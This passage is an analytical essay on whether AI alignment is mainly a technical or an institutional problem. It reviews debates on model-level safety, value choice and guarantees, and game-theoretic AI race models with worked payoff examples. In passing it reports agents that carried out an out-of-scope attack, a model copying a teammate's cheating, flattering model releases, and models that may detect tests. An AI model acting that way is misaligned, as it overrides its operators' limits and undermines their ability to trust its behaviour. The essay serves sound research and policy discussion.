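| Task | Does the technology contain most of the cause and effect? | Are the criteria clear? | Is there a standard core to improve? |
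|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what the operator intends | Mostly, because training changes the model itself | Yes, for work that people can judge | Yes, in current training methods |
| Checking | Partly, because someone has to act on the result | Yes for known faults, less so if a model can tell that it is in a test | Partly, in benchmarks and monitors |
| Choosing whose intentions count | No | No, because people disagree about the criteria themselves | No |
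| Paying for safety | Only if safety becomes cheap | The costs are fairly clear, the accidents avoided are not | Partly, in cheaper methods |
| Effects of many systems | Only where one owner controls them all | Often within a team, seldom for a whole society | Barely, in software for testing teams |

Training a system to follow its operator is the part of alignment most like vaccination, because a well-trained model behaves well for a careless operator as well as for a careful one. Checking a model's behavior depends more on institutions, because a test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result. For example, OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT even though its testers thought it felt slightly off.

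Choosing whose intentions count doesn't meet the rule about clear criteria, and research can't change that, because any standard for a good choice of values is itself a value that people may reject. The last two tasks depend on who controls the agents, since a company can set rules and budgets for its own agents but not for its competitors'.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* divides misalignment along similar lines. A system can have the wrong objective, people can lack the information to supervise it, or it can serve some people at the expense of others. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the rest. The paper concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance, though it presents this view as a complement to technical work, not a replacement. That conclusion fits the choice of whom to serve much better than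 the problem of a wrong objective. An engineer can fix the game-playing boat that circles for points by changing its reward, without waiting for an institution to act.

### What speaks for the technical framing

Somebody has to invent a safety method before a legislature can require it. New York could pass its seat belt law only because carmakers were already fitting belts. A researcher studying how a weak model can supervise a strong one would gain little from a theory of justice. If the field expected everyone to settle whose values count before starting work, engineers would spend their time on a question they have no special skill in answering, and safety methods would take longer to develop.

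Technical work also lets people find out when they are wrong. Once OpenAI began scoring answers for flattery, it could see whether a new model flattered less. Reading teachers have had a century of research without that kind of feedback. Scores can mislead, as the work on "safetywashing" showed, but researchers also found that problem by measuring.

A cheap method can spread without a treaty, as training on human feedback did. This matters most in countries with weak regulators or governments that refuse to cooperate with others. Even a partial fix may provide time, as Weinberg hoped. If containment keeps experimental agents off the internet for two years, legislators have that long to write a law.

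These arguments are strongest for the first two tasks. They offer little guidance on whose intentions should count, beyond the claim that somebody else can decide. Extra time also helps only if people use it well, and a partial fix can make them less inclined to use it. For example, the air conditioners Weinberg imagined for Watts might have reduced unrest for one summer while leaving city officials with less reason to reform the police.

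### Whether safety is a property of the model

Companies test their models before release partly because they assume that people can judge a model's safety without knowing who uses it or where. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reject this assumption for most kinds of misuse.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email itself may only mention an urgent deadline at work. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model never sees, so the model could avoid ever writing a phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

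Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask questions that also come up in ordinary bioengineering. A propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false posts did.

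They would therefore put most defences outside the model. Email scanners and lists of blocked websites already stop phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveals far more than the model can learn from a single request. They also want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses, because developers have a reason to avoid finding them. If a developer finds that its model is useful to hackers and has no way to prevent this, it must admit that it is knowingly releasing such a model.

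The essay makes exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. It originally included intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model has no way to detect whether the person consented. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction but added that many developers sensibly refuse to produce any nude images. The argument then depends on how much users lose when a model refuses a whole category of requests. They lose little if it refuses all nudity and would lose a great deal if it refused all email, and many requests fall somewhere in between.

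Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), argues roughly that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. Deciding where each belongs takes skill, and O'Keefe thinks blanket statements for or against work on models do not help. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is useful, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

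Another response is to supply the missing context about who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that providers verify their users, for example by confirming where they work. A position at a research institute is harder to fake than a cover story in a prompt. A model could then answer a verified virologist's question and refuse the same question from an unverified user. The provider would need both software to do this and institutes willing to vouch for their staff.

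The essay is mainly about misuse and says that its argument applies less strongly to accidents. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, no malicious user concealed anything from OpenAI's agents, which had enough context to describe the attack as out of scope and went ahead anyway. Vaid's experiments also suggest that the model itself matters, because Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's cheating while another model usually did. Yet Srinivasan and colleagues got very different results from a single model by changing how its team was organised. A buyer who asks whether a model is safe therefore needs to specify which failure they mean.

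### Whether technique and values come apart

A perfect test of whether a system does what somebody wants would not settle whose wishes it should follow. Gabriel doubted that engineers could finish the technical part first and add the values afterwards. Grietzer (2024) shares this doubt in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* and calls the belief that the two tasks can be completely separated "content indifference".

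The essay, written for the non-profit AI Objectives Institute, lists six problems that people call the alignment problem. They include avoiding a takeover, making a system's reasoning intelligible, protecting people's ability to run their own lives, and reaching good long-term outcomes. Anyone who treats one as central is relying on a theory of how it relates to the others, but can leave that theory unstated because all six have the same name. A reader objected that broad labels are still useful, since nobody complains that "ethics" covers many questions.

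Grietzer mainly criticises what the essay calls the Berkeley Model, named after a research group at the University of California. On this view, an advanced AI agent either learns human values or tries to take over, so teaching it human values would solve nearly everything. Grietzer replies that people are kind to their friends without fully knowing what those friends want from life, so a system might be safe without complete knowledge of anyone's values. Knowing what people value also differs from caring about it, as Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project suggested.

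Like Gabriel, Grietzer suspects that some goals are easier to specify with one training method than with another. Training on human feedback supports this somewhat, because the reward model combines raters' conflicting judgments into a single score. A developer who wanted to give a minority a veto would have to change the method as well as the raters.

For many purposes, though, the two jobs can be separated well enough. A developer that trains a model on written principles can rewrite a principle and train again. Tools for halting an agent or keeping it offline work the same way whatever its owner values. Grietzer also grants that companies can use advanced AI for their own ends only if they can control it to some extent. Solving the technical problem would therefore make it more urgent to decide whom the system serves.

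Großmann adds that widely used AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them. For instance, daily contact with AI might make people more willing to let it act on its own. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process, but Großmann answers that this only replaces the search for the right values with a search for the right process. That is true, but societies have much more experience with fair procedures than with agreed values. Elections, courts and public consultations are imperfect examples of such procedures, and all were developed without machine learning.

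### Whether anyone can guarantee alignment

Großmann also argues, partly from results in computer science, that alignment has no general solution even when people agree on a fixed target. Theorists have proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. A procedure exists for ordinary neural networks, but checking even simple properties is NP-complete, which means that every known method can become impractically slow as the network grows. A finite number of tests also cannot, in general, certify a system that may face an unlimited variety of situations.

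These results describe the worst case, as he acknowledges. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs will. Engineers can choose a design that is easier to check, or restrict where the system operates. Under one proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, a verifier would show that a system meets a safety specification within a mathematical model of the world. Großmann replies that such a guarantee is only as good as the model, and that nobody has an accurate model of an open, changing society.

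His claim that alignment is "not solvable" therefore means that nobody can give a general guarantee. Cars never had one either, and they became much safer. The importance of a guarantee depends on the harm. If people can recover from a failure and learn from it, a falling failure rate may be enough, as long as it falls faster than use grows. For the catastrophe that MIRI fears, even a small remaining chance could be too high.

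Großmann's third claim, that alignment would not be enough even if it worked, does not depend on a theorem. He imagines a small group of hackers who can attack familiar systems but now face one built on software they don't know. An aligned assistant explains the software, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each answer is acceptable by itself, but together they may remove the only obstacle to the attack. He concludes that people should not put off other protections while waiting for a solution that may never come.

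### An alignment tax for two firms

Paying for safety when rivals do not would remain a problem even if every technical method worked. In an invented example, two firms earn 50 each, and a safety measure costs a firm c, its alignment tax. A firm that skips the measure while its rival adopts it can offer a cheaper or faster product and takes c from the rival. Each firm that skips it also adds 8 to both firms' expected accident losses, because an accident at one damages trust in the whole industry.

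If the measure costs 10, each firm earns the following:

| | If its rival adopts the measure | If its rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm adopts | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 10 − 10 − 8 = 22 |
| The firm skips | 50 + 10 − 8 = 52 | 50 − 8 − 8 = 34 |

A firm earns 12 more by skipping the measure, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore skip it and earn 34 each, although each would have earned 40 if both had adopted it. In general, a firm that skips gains 2c, because it saves the cost c and also does better against its rival, but it loses 8 through its own added risk. It adopts the measure unprompted only if c is below 4. If both firms adopt, each earns 50 − c, which is more than 34 as long as c is below 16.

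| Cost of the measure | Without a rule | With an enforced rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Both adopt | Nothing changes |
| Between 4 and 16 | Both skip | Both firms are better off |
| Above 16 | Both skip | Both firms are worse off, so only harm to outsiders can justify it |

At a cost of 20, for instance, a rule would leave each firm with 30 instead of 34. The two firms would lose 8 in total, so the rule is worth having only if it prevents more than 8 in harm to other people.

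The value of research that makes a measure cheaper can depend on whether an institution exists to require the measure. In the example, if researchers cut the cost from 10 to 3, both firms adopt the measure without a law. If they cut it from 20 to 10, neither firm changes its behaviour, but both would now gain from a rule that they would previously have opposed.

If a measure costs 10, a fine has to exceed 12 to make skipping it unprofitable. If inspectors catch only half of the firms that skip, the fine has to exceed 24, so better monitoring allows a smaller fine. If the law instead made each firm compensate its rival for the loss of 8 it inflicts, firms would adopt any measure costing less than 8, but not one costing 10.

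A company like OpenAI can estimate how much computing its monitoring takes. Nobody can estimate the expected loss from accidents nearly as well, and a company under pressure has a reason to guess low.

### When rivals use up a gain in safety

The two firms can only adopt the measure or skip it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models competing teams that choose how much safety to give up. Each of n teams has a random level of skill at building AI, between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

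Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and that one team considers a tiny cut in safety:

1. The cut raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because a rival's AI would have worked with probability s too.
2. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n.
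3. The gain and the loss balance when s × e / μ = 1/n.

This gives the level of safety that every team chooses, up to a maximum of 1:

s = μ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can gain an advantage by skimping on safety. Suppose that no team knows its own capability or its rivals', that capability and safety matter equally in the race (μ = 1), and that each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (enmity, e = 1). Two teams then each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster in the model falls to zero.

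Information makes this race more dangerous. With two teams and the same numbers, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own skill or both teams' skills. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has an added reason to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points the same way. It reports that unsafe choices followed the state of the competition, not the level of risk or people's attitudes to risk.

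Later models cover what happens when researchers discover how to make AI safer. The group Modeling Cooperation describes one by Robert Trager and co-authors in which a breakthrough makes systems safer at any given level of performance. Companies can respond by taking more risk, as Peltzman argued drivers do, and build more powerful systems than they would have before. The model adds competition between companies, which can cancel out the whole safety gain.

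Safety research still makes systems safer if companies are already building the most powerful ones they can, because they can't trade the added safety for more performance. The model therefore implies, oddly, that safety research may do the most good when companies are careless. If they are already fairly careful, small improvements may achieve nothing, and only large ones are sure to help.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives illustrative numbers for a race among three laboratories. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If the rule can delay them by at most a year, the chance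 is 47%.

Each laboratory bears only part of the danger it adds but keeps the whole advantage of arriving early. In Gan's calculation, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the common rule requires. The starting figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan set the importance of arriving first to make the race run at the assumed speed. The results therefore show how the forces interact but are not forecasts.

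Gan's model is more encouraging about technical work. If each month of safety research yielded 25% more knowledge and laboratories kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. In the model, the laboratories respond by speeding up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, this faster race cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. On these numbers, safety research is well worth doing, but a shared rule reduces the risk far more.

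The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is not such a rule. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and predicts that it will not slow the race, although the audits may lower the risk. In the two-firm example, if there were no penalty for breaking a promise, both firms would still skip any measure that costs more than 4.

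A rule may need less enforcement if the danger is obvious. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can stop developing at any time and keep earning from what they have built. Once the danger is high enough, each wants to stop as long as the other does. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause.

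If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly, neither can count on the other to follow in time, and they may race until disaster. Stopping also depends on trust. In one version of the model, a firm may face a rival that never stops, and if both firms think this is likely enough, they always race until disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about skill makes a race more dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, prompt news that a rival has stopped helps. Engineers could supply some of this news by inventing ways for outsiders to confirm that a company has halted a training run. This technical work would support an agreement but would not align any AI system.

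### Who answers for the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people keep treating safety as a property of the model because it would be convenient if it were. Researchers could apply the methods they already have. Companies could establish that a model is safe enough to release, and would be liable only if that guarantee failed. But if the same model can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another, it is much less clear who should be liable.

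Meanwhile, other people bear much of the burden. Now that AI can produce a realistic video of anything, everyone has to learn new ways to tell whether a video is genuine. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should share this burden, since they keep the profits from good uses, but that the law has no way to make them do so. As a first step, the two would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

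The criticism is fair when a company chooses its own test and treats a pass as the end of its responsibility. But a technical standard can make a company easier to hold to account. A court can check a door latch against the number in a federal standard. To assess California's charge that OpenAI's test environment was flawed, a court needs some idea of what a sound one looks like. A standard's effect on accountability depends on whether someone other than the company sets it, and whether meeting it settles every claim against the company.

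Describing a failure as misalignment can also draw attention away from the people who made the decisions. Großmann insists that whoever deploys an agent, or gives it money and computing power, should remain identifiable and answerable for what it does. This requirement is compatible with the technical framing.

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor, with Rishi Bommasani, announced a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe alignment as one of many defences. They say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover. One reason they emphasise it is that they expect very capable models to remain widely available, so even if the leading companies align their models, people will have to cope with models that others have not aligned.

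Kapoor and colleagues see existing institutions as something to redesign, much as engineers redesign a model, rather than preserve as they are. For example, they want to ask whether clinical trials could become faster and still be reliable, perhaps by doing more of the testing on computers. Many people only observe that trials will still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery.

Resilience is most useful against harm that people can survive and learn from. Email scanners improved over two decades because phishing kept happening and no single attack was fatal. Resilience would help much less against a takeover by a superintelligence. People who think a takeover is likely will put more weight on aligning the system beforehand or stopping its development. Someone who expects a long series of smaller failures has good reason to spend more on hospitals, election offices and software that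 can withstand them.
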